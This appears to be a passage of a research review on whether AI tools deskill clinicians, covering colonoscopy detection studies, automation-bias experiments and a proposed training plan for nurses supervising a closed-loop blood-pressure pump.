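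Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, and suggest that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it has made the doctors in the comparison group worse. AI seemed to add about 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but to subtract about 3 compared with the months before it was introduced. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, finds this suggestion hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

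The fall may have mattered less to patients than it first appears. Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These results don't suggest that doctors missed anything important, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

### What the researchers and their critics concluded

The researchers have described their finding with varying confidence. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Romańczyk said in an interview, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, that the team could not tell whether doctors had seen less without AI or had examined patients differently. The team did not test whether the effect was reversible.

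Three letters to the journal followed. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the doctors may have shifted their attention rather than lost skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each finding. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish data do not show where the doctors' attention went. Better exposure of the bowel lining should have raised detection when the software was on.

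Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They feared that doctors would wait for the software's markings instead of searching, and that trainees might never learn to search well. They also mentioned sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also become cancer but were not included in the Polish detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

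Zhou was mainly concerned that the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment could not remove. She also noted that the overall unaided detection rate, 25.7%, was well below the 35% target for American doctors, so the result might not apply to them. Doctors with high rates have more to lose, as Centre 3 did, but their search habits may also be harder to disturb.

Much of the press coverage was less careful. The summary above *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) said that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians". The article also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But the evidence that using AI weakens doctors' unaided detection was still essentially one uncontrolled comparison, and other teams had by then obtained different results.

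### Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The centre put detection software in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. For each group, they plotted a running total of how far results differed from the expected rate, so that a lasting change in performance would change the slope of the line.

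Adenoma detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced kept improving when they worked without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called this a "reassuring signal", but noted that the study covered a single centre and that some of its authors had helped to develop the software. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors. This must be wrong, because all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced. The Japanese study's length is also a weakness, because doctors may improve for many reasons over three years, and this improvement could hide a loss caused by AI.

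A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without software, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But large growths and cancers are usually easy to see, so it seems more likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without software despite the matching. If so, differences between the patients could also have affected the trend in unaided detection.

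*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial with a cleaner sequence. Each of 13 doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, because Norway's national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

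| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the original (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. The trial's measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which doctors are most likely to overlook and which the software may help most in finding.

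Pedersen and colleagues think both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The experienced Norwegians' final examinations came an average of about four months after their examinations with AI, which left time for old habits to return. A fall in performance that disappears within months would suggest a change of habit more than a lost skill.

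Timing does not explain the Japanese result, though. Doctors at that centre were also using the software for some patients while the researchers measured their work without it, and their unaided detection held up. The amount of exposure does not explain the difference either, since the experienced Norwegians each did about 181 colonoscopies with AI, more than four times the Polish average in the analysed data. On present evidence, something particular to the Polish centres or that winter is at least as likely as the software to have caused the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, changes in patients and the season as possible explanations.

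### Detection software and closed-loop devices

Detection software takes over less of a doctor's work than a closed-loop device does. The doctor still steers the camera, sees every image and removes the growths, so almost all of the skill stays in daily use. The software adds marks to the screen, which the doctor can ignore, and does not act on the patient.

A blood-pressure pump takes over dosing completely, so an anaesthetist whose department uses it for every major operation might go months without adjusting norepinephrine by hand. The Polish doctors, by contrast, did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. The reassuring findings from Japan and Norway therefore give little reason to expect that anaesthetists would keep their skill at manual dosing after two years with a pump. The decline among the Polish doctors does not provide an estimate of how much skill would be lost,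 because lack of practice probably did not cause it.

A hospital could test people who use these pumps by copying the Norwegian sequence. It would measure how well anaesthetists control blood pressure by hand, introduce the pump for a year, and then measure them again. Using a simulated patient would avoid the Polish study's problem, because every doctor would face the same bleed both times.

### What people lose when they stop practising

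Researchers outside medicine have studied lack of practice more directly, and Gan and Gan summarise several of these studies. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that people lose unused skills, and that skill at mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy fades faster than skill at physical ones. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) later studied safety-critical professions and found that retention also depends on the quality of the original training, practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task.

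Casner and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to test airline pilots who normally relied on cockpit automation. The pilots had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what has to happen next. Someone who judged them only by their manual control could therefore have overestimated how ready they were to take over.

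A clinician could give the same false impression. If a pump fails, an anaesthetist might smoothly take over the norepinephrine and bring the blood pressure back to 130 mmHg. The dosing is good, but if the patient is bleeding, the anaesthetist has repeated the pump's mistake of treating the pressure and not the bleeding. A test that scores how steadily someone holds the pressure would miss this, so it needs to include a patient for whom steady pressure is the wrong goal.

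In *Flying the needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach to landing by hand. Recent flying practice predicted performance better than either total flying experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. If the same holds for dosing, seniority would be a poor way to choose who takes over from a pump, because a consultant with 20 years of experience who has used a pump for the past two years may do worse by hand than a junior doctor who dosed by hand last week.

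These two studies link practice with performance but do not show that automation caused the difference. Pilots who fly by hand more often may enjoy it more or may have been better at it to begin with. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the needles* as evidence that too much automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. That claim is somewhat stronger than a link with recent practice can support.

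### Pilots as a comparison for clinicians

Flying an approach by hand is much like dosing by hand. The pilot sees an error in the flight path, corrects it and waits for the aircraft to respond. The anaesthetist does the same with blood pressure, using a drug that takes a little time to work. Studies of manual flying are therefore a fair guide to which part of dosing depends on recent practice.

The flying studies are a weaker guide to diagnosis. Pilots know how their aircraft should respond, and a simulator can reproduce that response closely. Patients differ, so the same dose of a drug can raise one person's blood pressure sharply and barely affect another's. An anaesthetist who takes over also has to find out why the blood pressure is falling, often with incomplete information. If thinking skills fade faster than control skills even among pilots, clinicians have reason to be concerned about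 losing theirs, but the flying studies cannot show how fast that would happen.

Clinicians may also get more related practice than pilots do. An anaesthetist who never adjusts a norepinephrine infusion may still inject other vasopressors by hand, treat patients who are not on a pump and see bleeding in other operations. A nurse on a unit where every patient has a pump would get less of this practice. Two people who use the same device could therefore lose different amounts of skill, depending on what else they do.

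Hospitals would need to record how often staff work by hand before they could study how long use of automation affects skill. Aviation has struggled to do this. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 a US government inspector found the aviation regulator poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. A pump that logs every change of mode could give a hospital better information, if someone matches the log to the person at the controls.

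### Skills that people never acquire

All of this research concerns people who had the skill before they began to rely on automation. A nurse who qualifies on a ward full of closed-loop pumps may never learn to dose by hand. Suppose an experienced nurse and a new nurse both score 65 out of 100 on a test of manual dosing. If the experienced nurse scored 80 before the pumps arrived, that nurse has lost some skill and can probably relearn it with some practice, but a new nurse who has never scored higher than 65 needs to be taught.

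Researchers can measure a loss of skill by comparing people with their own earlier results. To find out whether a device prevents learning, they have to compare people who trained with it to similar people who trained without it.

A ward's average score can mislead because it reflects changes in staff as well as changes in individual skill. Suppose 20 nurses each score 80, then ten retire and are replaced by nurses who score 60. The average falls to 70, although nobody has lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues avoided this problem by including only doctors who had worked in both periods.

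Detection software helps beginners while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. This does not establish that using AI makes them more skilled, and the review calls the effect on their later unaided performance the priority question for future research.

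In early results from the Norwegian trial, the detection rate of seven such doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. About half of the gain remained, but this may be because the last group of patients was older. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the estimate is imprecise.

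Even an unchanged result is hard to interpret when the doctors are beginners, because they might have been expected to improve in the 17 months, on average, between their first and final examinations. The software could have held back their learning without making them any worse. Or they might already have reached a plateau, as trainees did after about 300 colonoscopies in a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite. A comparison group that trained for the same period without AI would have shown which explanation was right.

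How learners use AI assistance may matter as much as whether they have it. Gan and Gan describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a new set of programming tools, and the effect varied with how they interacted with it. Detection software could affect trainees in a similar way. A trainee who searches the image before looking at the software's marks gets feedback on every search, while one who waits for a mark gets very little practice at searching.

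A closed-loop pump offers fewer chances to learn in this way because it acts without a clinician's approval. A trainee could still predict each change in the infusion rate and compare the prediction with what the pump does. That would teach them how the pump responds, which is useful for a supervisor, but they would not experience the consequences of their own mistakes. If the pump corrects every fall within two minutes, they may also never see what an untreated fall looks like.

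### Which clinical skills are most at risk

The risk that the blood-pressure pump poses to each skill depends on how much clinicians still practise it, how quickly that kind of skill fades and whether they ever learned it. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody seems to have tracked these skills over time in clinicians who use such a pump.

| Skill | Practice that remains with the pump | Risk for experienced staff | Risk for new staff |
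|---|---|---|---|
| Working out why a patient needs more drug | Some, if they watch the infusion rate and treat other patients | High, because thinking skills seem to fade fastest | High |
| Estimating how much drug a patient should need | Little, because the pump works out the dose | High | High |
| Adjusting the infusion by hand | Almost none, unless the pump is off | Moderate, and greater the longer they go without practice | High |
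| Checking the patient and the equipment regularly | As much as staff choose to do | Moderate, but probably a habit that can recover | Moderate |
| Connecting lines and levelling the pressure sensor | As much as before | Low | Low |

The skills at the bottom of the table are the easiest to observe, and seeing staff set up the pump correctly every day could reassure a hospital. The skills at the top are harder to observe and matter most when the pump is holding a bleeding patient's pressure at 130 mmHg. Adjusting the infusion by hand has a moderate rating for experienced staff because pilots kept their control skills fairly well, but losing this skill would have immediate consequences. A clinician who is slow to work out why pressure is falling can call a colleague, but one who cannot dose by hand may have only a few minutes before the patient comes to harm.

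## Training: what is proposed and what has been tested

An anaesthetist who doses unsteadily after two years with a pump needs practice at dosing, but more dosing practice is unlikely to help a nurse who never looks at the infusion rate. Trainers have five main options: teach staff how the device works, let them experience its failures, schedule work without it, test staff without it, or have newcomers learn the task by hand first. Experimenters have studied the effect of experiencing failures most directly, although their participants were engineering students, not clinicians.

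### Teaching how the device works and where it fails

The cheapest option is a course on what the device measures, how it decides and when it stops being reliable. It is meant to correct misunderstandings, such as a nurse's belief that the pump is managing the whole circulation. Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024), in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, suggest a few hours of general teaching for every clinician, followed by training on each product they use, including which patients it does not suit and how its errors show up in daily work. They reason that clinicians can learn to spot the signs of an error even when nobody can explain its cause.

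Misra and colleagues propose making the vendor responsible for the first course, but they warn that a hospital that depends on the vendor may miss risks specific to its own wards. A pump manufacturer can explain the maximum infusion rate but probably does not know that one unit disconnects most infusions for every CT scan, so someone from that unit has to help write the course.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule from aviation. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step, or switch it off, and fly by hand until they understand the situation again. The rule gives a confused supervisor a definite step to take, but it needs adapting for a blood-pressure pump. If the pump is at its maximum rate because the patient is bleeding, manual dosing does not treat the bleeding. A nurse would do better to call for help and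 check the pressure with a cuff before deciding whether to take over.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps. In *Investigating flight crew recovery capabilities*, ten airline crews flew a full simulator without knowing that a system would fail. Crews that showed good knowledge of the automation, a suitable attitude towards it, sound procedures and good teamwork performed much better than crews that lacked these. However, the study had only ten crews and did not assign them different training, so the better crews may simply have been better pilots in every respect.

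Knowing that a device can fail does not by itself make people check it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates track a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

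These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still relied on it when it was wrong. Using it was sensible, because it raised their overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89. But they also needed to keep checking the gauges, and the warning did not get them to do so.

Longer courses have not clearly done better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when given flawed advice. Nurses still need a course on the pump to know what a rising infusion rate could mean, but the course does little to ensure that they check the rate.

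### Experiencing failures in training

The FDA suggests adding simulation to the ordinary course. It says trainees may need to *experience* complacency, automation bias and lost awareness, along with failed alarms and rare critical events. It expects this to encourage critical thinking and give trainees practice recovering from their own mistakes.

For the blood-pressure pump, a trainee might look after two simulated patients, one whose pressure stays at 130 mmHg and one who needs constant attention. After 20 minutes the first patient starts to bleed, and the pump raises the norepinephrine to maintain the pressure, which hides the bleeding. Afterwards, the instructor replays the pump's log to show how long the rate had been climbing before anyone looked, so the trainee learns from making the mistake rather than hearing about it in a lecture.

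*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether such experience changes behaviour. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that ran by itself but sometimes developed faults. An automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed each fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the tanks, flow rates and recent trends for themselves, and also had two other small tasks.

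The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, one group worked with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly. For the other group, the aid failed to flag two of the ten, and the experimenters told the students what they had missed. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that handled the first nine faults correctly but did not flag the tenth.

Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also looked up information roughly a third more often while everything seemed normal. Each group had about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

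When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group overlooked it, compared with 18% of the students who had experienced failures in training. One unexpected failure had made the warned students almost as watchful as the other group. On a ward, that first failure would occur during a patient's care, which is a good reason for clinicians to experience one in a simulator first.

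The experience did not help with every kind of error. At the end, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then the aid had missed at least two faults for every student. The students had learned not to rely on it to detect every fault, but most still trusted its diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms.

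Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey repeated the test of wrong diagnoses with 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). All had first passed a test of finding faults by hand, and the experimenters told them always to check the aid's diagnosis. The aid then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct ones (20.4%). The comparison depends on only 11 errors, so it is less certain than one might expect from a study of 88 students.

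Reichenbach and colleagues followed two of their groups over two hours of work. Students who had seen an early failure looked up 97% of the information needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92% among those who had not, and they did not take significantly longer. This result is mildly reassuring for hospitals that might worry about failure training slowing their staff with needless checks.

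Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row followed the wrong one no more often than those who had seen five, which took only half an hour. A training session may therefore be long enough to produce complacency, although months with a reliable pump could produce stronger complacency. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, and four of those five seem not to have taken it in. Instructors should therefore ask a nurse how the infusion rate has changed in the past hour and why, rather than rely on a record that the nurse opened the trend screen.

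Both experiments tested students within hours of the failure they had encountered. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts for months or appears in experienced nurses. No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to encounter failures of a closed-loop device in training and then measured how well they supervised it.

Ong and colleagues propose regular simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians learn when to trust, question or override it. Their article is an opinion piece by eye specialists and airline flight-safety staff, and it reports no trial. They note that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, an average of 16 hours a year. A unit with 60 nurses that matched this would need instructors, a simulator and 960 hours of nursing time a year, about half of a full-time post. Medicine already has small versions of such training.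 For example, some eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery, but mostly on their own initiative.

### Why reviews and experiments seem to disagree

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on both student experiments, so the conflicting findings do not come from rival groups of researchers. Differences in the kind of training and the kind of error explain most of the conflict.

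Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested explicit teaching about automation bias in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). People who were taught about it followed wrong instructions less often than those who weren't, but missed just as many events that the automation failed to announce. Two people working together did no better than one, which is discouraging for a hospital that plans to rely on a second nurse.

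| What people received in training | When the automation stays silent | When the automation gives wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching about automation bias (Skitka and colleagues) | No improvement | Fewer errors |
| Experience of missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | 18% missed the first failure, compared with 80% | No improvement |
| Experience of a wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Not tested | 4.5% followed it, compared with 20.4% |

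None of these methods eliminated errors, so the review is right that training does not prevent the problem. But the experiments show that training can reduce the particular error people have practised, at least for a few hours. This may help explain why Sterz and colleagues find that the benefits of training people to oversee automation seem inconsistent. A study that trains people on one kind of failure and tests them on another will probably find no benefit.

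Experience seems to prepare people better than warnings do for silent failures, the main danger with a pump that masks a bleed. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, all the students had been warned, but four in five were still unprepared. The evidence on wrong advice is more mixed. Teaching reduced errors caused by wrong advice in one experiment, but one in five warned students still made them in another.

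A course for pump supervisors should therefore include each important type of failure. A slow bleed with normal pressure trains nurses to look for problems when no alarm sounds. A kinked catheter that makes the pressure read too low trains them to question the measurement. A blocked drug line and an unexpected change to fallback mode need their own scenarios. Like any test of supervisors, the course also needs scenarios in which the pump works correctly.

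### Scheduled practice and recency rules

Scheduled work without the device is meant to prevent manual skills from fading, which failure training does not do. A nurse, for example, regularly adjusts norepinephrine manually. The evidence for this approach is mainly the link between pilots' recent practice and how well they fly by hand. The practice takes staff time and, if it involves real patients, may make their blood pressure less well controlled.

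Nuclear power and aviation have turned the idea into recency requirements, which Gan and Gan summarise. A licensed operator at a US nuclear reactor must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

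A hospital could not simply copy the reactor rule, because a nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week would meet it in the second week of each quarter, even if the pump had done all the dosing. The airline rule is a better model because it counts a specific task. The equivalent might be three sessions of manual dosing every 90 days, although no study has shown that three is the right number for nurses. Three sessions with very stable patients would also satisfy the rule but teach little. As Gan and Gan argue, the purpose of such a rule is to ensure a level of unaided ability, so a hospital has to measure that ability as well as count the sessions.

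Aviation also provides an example of a regulator encouraging practice without keeping track of it. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to include manual flying in routine operations and training, because constant use of automation does not reinforce the skill. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. In the 2016 audit mentioned earlier, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency could not easily tell how often pilots flew by hand and had no process for ensuring that pilots who trained to monitor automation stayed proficient without it.

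Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians do a minimum amount of unaided practice and handle a quota of cases without AI. A hospital that adopts such a quota should record each nurse's sessions from the start. Otherwise, a ward could report plenty of manual practice even if one nurse had done most of it.

### Testing people without the device

Regular tests show whether the practice is working and can reveal skill fade, but they do not repair it. In each test, the nurse treats simulated patients without the pump, and assessors compare the results with that nurse's earlier ones. Ong and colleagues note that hospitals rarely measure clinicians this way after their specialist examinations. One exception is the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly checks the accuracy of the people who grade its photographs.

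A short test says little about one person. Suppose a nurse passes by noticing both of two hidden bleeds. A nurse who notices 80% of such bleeds in the long run will pass 64% of the time, and a nurse who notices only half will pass 25% of the time:

*0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64*

*0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25*

The test would fail more than a third of the good nurses and pass a quarter of the weak ones. Adding scenarios would make it fairer but longer. It is safer to use each nurse's result to decide what they should practise next, and the unit's combined results to see whether skill is falling.

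Ong and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, since very high agreement might mean that they have stopped thinking for themselves. But if a system is right 99% of the time, a careful clinician will agree with it about 99% of the time and a careless one 100%, a difference of about two decisions in 200. For a closed-loop pump, the closest equivalent is how often a nurse intervenes. This measure has the same weakness, because a nurse may go months without intervening either through inattention or because the pump worked properly.

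Another proposal is the "surprise break", in which clinicians lose the AI without notice and have to continue alone. This is a good test of whether a nurse can take over dosing immediately, but not of whether the nurse would notice a hidden failure, because everyone can see that the pump is off. Surprise breaks should happen in a simulator, at least for drugs that act as fast as norepinephrine.

### Learning the task by hand first

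Newcomers may never acquire the skill that scheduled practice is meant to preserve. Ong and colleagues call this "never-skilling" and distinguish it from "mis-skilling", or learning the wrong thing. They take both terms from a 2025 article by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin on educational strategies for supervising the use of AI. Ong and colleagues propose that early training should prioritize independent reasoning and hands-on experience, and that hospitals should perhaps restrict access to AI until trainees are competent at the basics.

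A new nurse would therefore dose norepinephrine by hand, under supervision, before working with the pump. The nurse would learn how quickly patients respond, how much drug they usually need and what an untreated fall in blood pressure looks like. This knowledge would later help the nurse interpret a rising infusion rate.

A mammogram experiment offers indirect support for delaying access to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, all the groups scored around 80%. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced ones. Experience therefore helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The experiment compared people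 with different amounts of experience, so it cannot show that delaying access to AI would have the same benefit.

Some teachers introduce AI early and make its errors part of the lesson. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic task. The two approaches are compatible if students first attempt the problem alone. The order matters more with a closed-loop pump because the device leaves no dosing for the learner to attempt.

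New nurses who learn to work by hand first start supervising pumps later, and staff rotas have to allow for the delay. Training by hand also becomes harder to arrange as more patients are put on pumps. Once every suitable patient is on one, a new nurse can practise by hand only if the unit takes a patient off the pump or uses a simulator.

### Whether practice without the device harms patients

Taking the pump away so that a nurse can practise may be bad for the patient if the pump holds blood pressure better than people do. In the pooled trials above, closed-loop control increased time in the target range by about 34 percentage points, so an hour of manual dosing could reduce a patient's time in range by about 20 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* (Giri, Firdhos and Vida, 2025) reports a similar gap for depth of anaesthesia. Automated systems kept it on target 75% to 89% of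 the time, compared with 56% to 60% for clinicians.

The harm this would do is hard to estimate. The blood-pressure trials were too small to show whether tighter control improves patients' health, and Giri and colleagues note that most studies of automated anaesthesia took place under controlled conditions with selected patients. An hour slightly outside the range may have no effect on a healthy person but may matter a great deal to someone with failing kidneys. But a hospital that buys the pump expecting it to benefit patients cannot assume that withholding it is harmless.

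Most of the practice can take place away from patients. Gan and Gan cite research by McGaghie and colleagues (2011) in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. Instructors can also simulate a hidden bleed whenever they want, which they can't do on a ward. The manufacturer may already have suitable equipment from testing the pump on a simulated patient. But simulated patients may vary less than real ones, so nurses could learn patterns that don't hold for real patients.

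Practising on stored cases is cheaper. An instructor takes a past patient's records and reveals the pressure and infusion rate five minutes at a time. The nurse says what is happening, what it might mean and when they would go to the bedside. Four hours of treatment can fit into 15 minutes, with no risk to a patient. This exercises the reasoning that seems to fade fastest. However, the nurse cannot change the dose and see the result, so someone who practised only this way could become good at spotting problems but remain unskilled at dosing.

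A unit might still want some practice with real patients. Ong and colleagues write that pilots may fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. The medical equivalent would be adjusting the dose by hand for a stable patient who is on a small dose and has an arterial catheter in place, with an experienced colleague at the bedside and the pump ready to resume. The unit would set a limit beforehand, such as returning to automatic control if blood pressure stays out of range for two minutes. It should exclude patients for whom a brief fall in pressure could be dangerous, and decide with its ethics and safety staff what to tell patients and families.

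Such easy cases keep a nurse familiar with the controls and with how real patients respond. They do not prepare anyone for a crisis, so they can supplement simulation but not replace it. Refusing all such practice also puts patients at risk, because a pump may fail when nobody on duty can dose by hand. No study has measured both risks, so a hospital has reason to begin with the methods that put no patient at risk.

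### A one-year plan for an intensive care nurse

The plan below is for a nurse who has dosed norepinephrine by hand for several years and now has to supervise a closed-loop pump. It takes 25 hours of training in the first year. A newly qualified nurse would need a longer first stage, including supervised work with patients.

| When | What the nurse does | Hours | What rests on evidence | What is judgement |
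|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Doses by hand on a simulator and takes a first test without the pump | 6 | Experience gives some protection against wrong output | The number of hours |
| Week 3 | Learns the pump's limits, modes and alarms | 2 | Crews with better system knowledge handled a failure better | The content, which follows FDA's list |
| Week 4 | Supervises six simulated patients, four of whom have a pump that fails or masks a problem | 4 | Students who had experienced a type of failure handled it better later | The scenarios, and the assumption that nurses will respond as students did |
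| Months 2–11 | Reviews stored cases for half an hour each month | 5 | None directly | The whole exercise |
| Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Does three 20-minute sessions of manual dosing, mostly on a simulator | 4 | Recent practice goes with better manual flying in pilots | The frequency, which copies the airline rule |
| Months 6 and 12 | Repeats the first test with new patients and some time supervising the pump | 4 | Repeated testing is the way to detect a loss of skill | The interval and the pass mark |

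In week 4, each simulated patient takes 40 minutes, with 25 for supervising and 15 for discussion. The four problem cases are the slow bleed, the false low reading, the blocked drug line and the change to fallback mode. The nurse does not know the order of the cases and looks after a second patient throughout, so that they have to divide their attention. During the discussion, the nurse explains what they were watching and why, and then the instructor shows the log.

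The nurse will expect trouble after that session, so later failures should be less predictable. In one quarterly session, the instructor can have a simulated patient bleed while the nurse doses by hand, to see whether the nurse asks why the dose keeps rising.

The tests in months 6 and 12 measure how quickly the nurse notices a problem, whether they identify the cause, how steadily they dose and how often they intervene when nothing is wrong. If the nurse notices the bleed but the pressure swings under manual control, they need more dosing practice. If they dose well but overlook a rising rate while the pump is running, another failure session would be more useful, and the manager should also ask whether nurses on that ward have time to check it. A nurse who misses a quarter's practice does a supervised session before looking after a pump alone. This rule is adapted from the one for reactor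 operators, but 40 hours would probably be excessive for a single task.

For a unit with 60 such nurses, the first year would take 1,500 hours, or 40 working weeks of one full-time nurse, excluding instructors' time. In later years, the unit could drop the 12 hours of introductory training and keep one four-hour failure session, which leaves 17 hours per nurse. No one knows whether one failure session a year is enough, because the student experiments followed people only for hours. The unit could find out by giving a randomly chosen half of its nurses a second session at six months, then comparing how quickly the two halves notice a hidden bleed at the end of the year.
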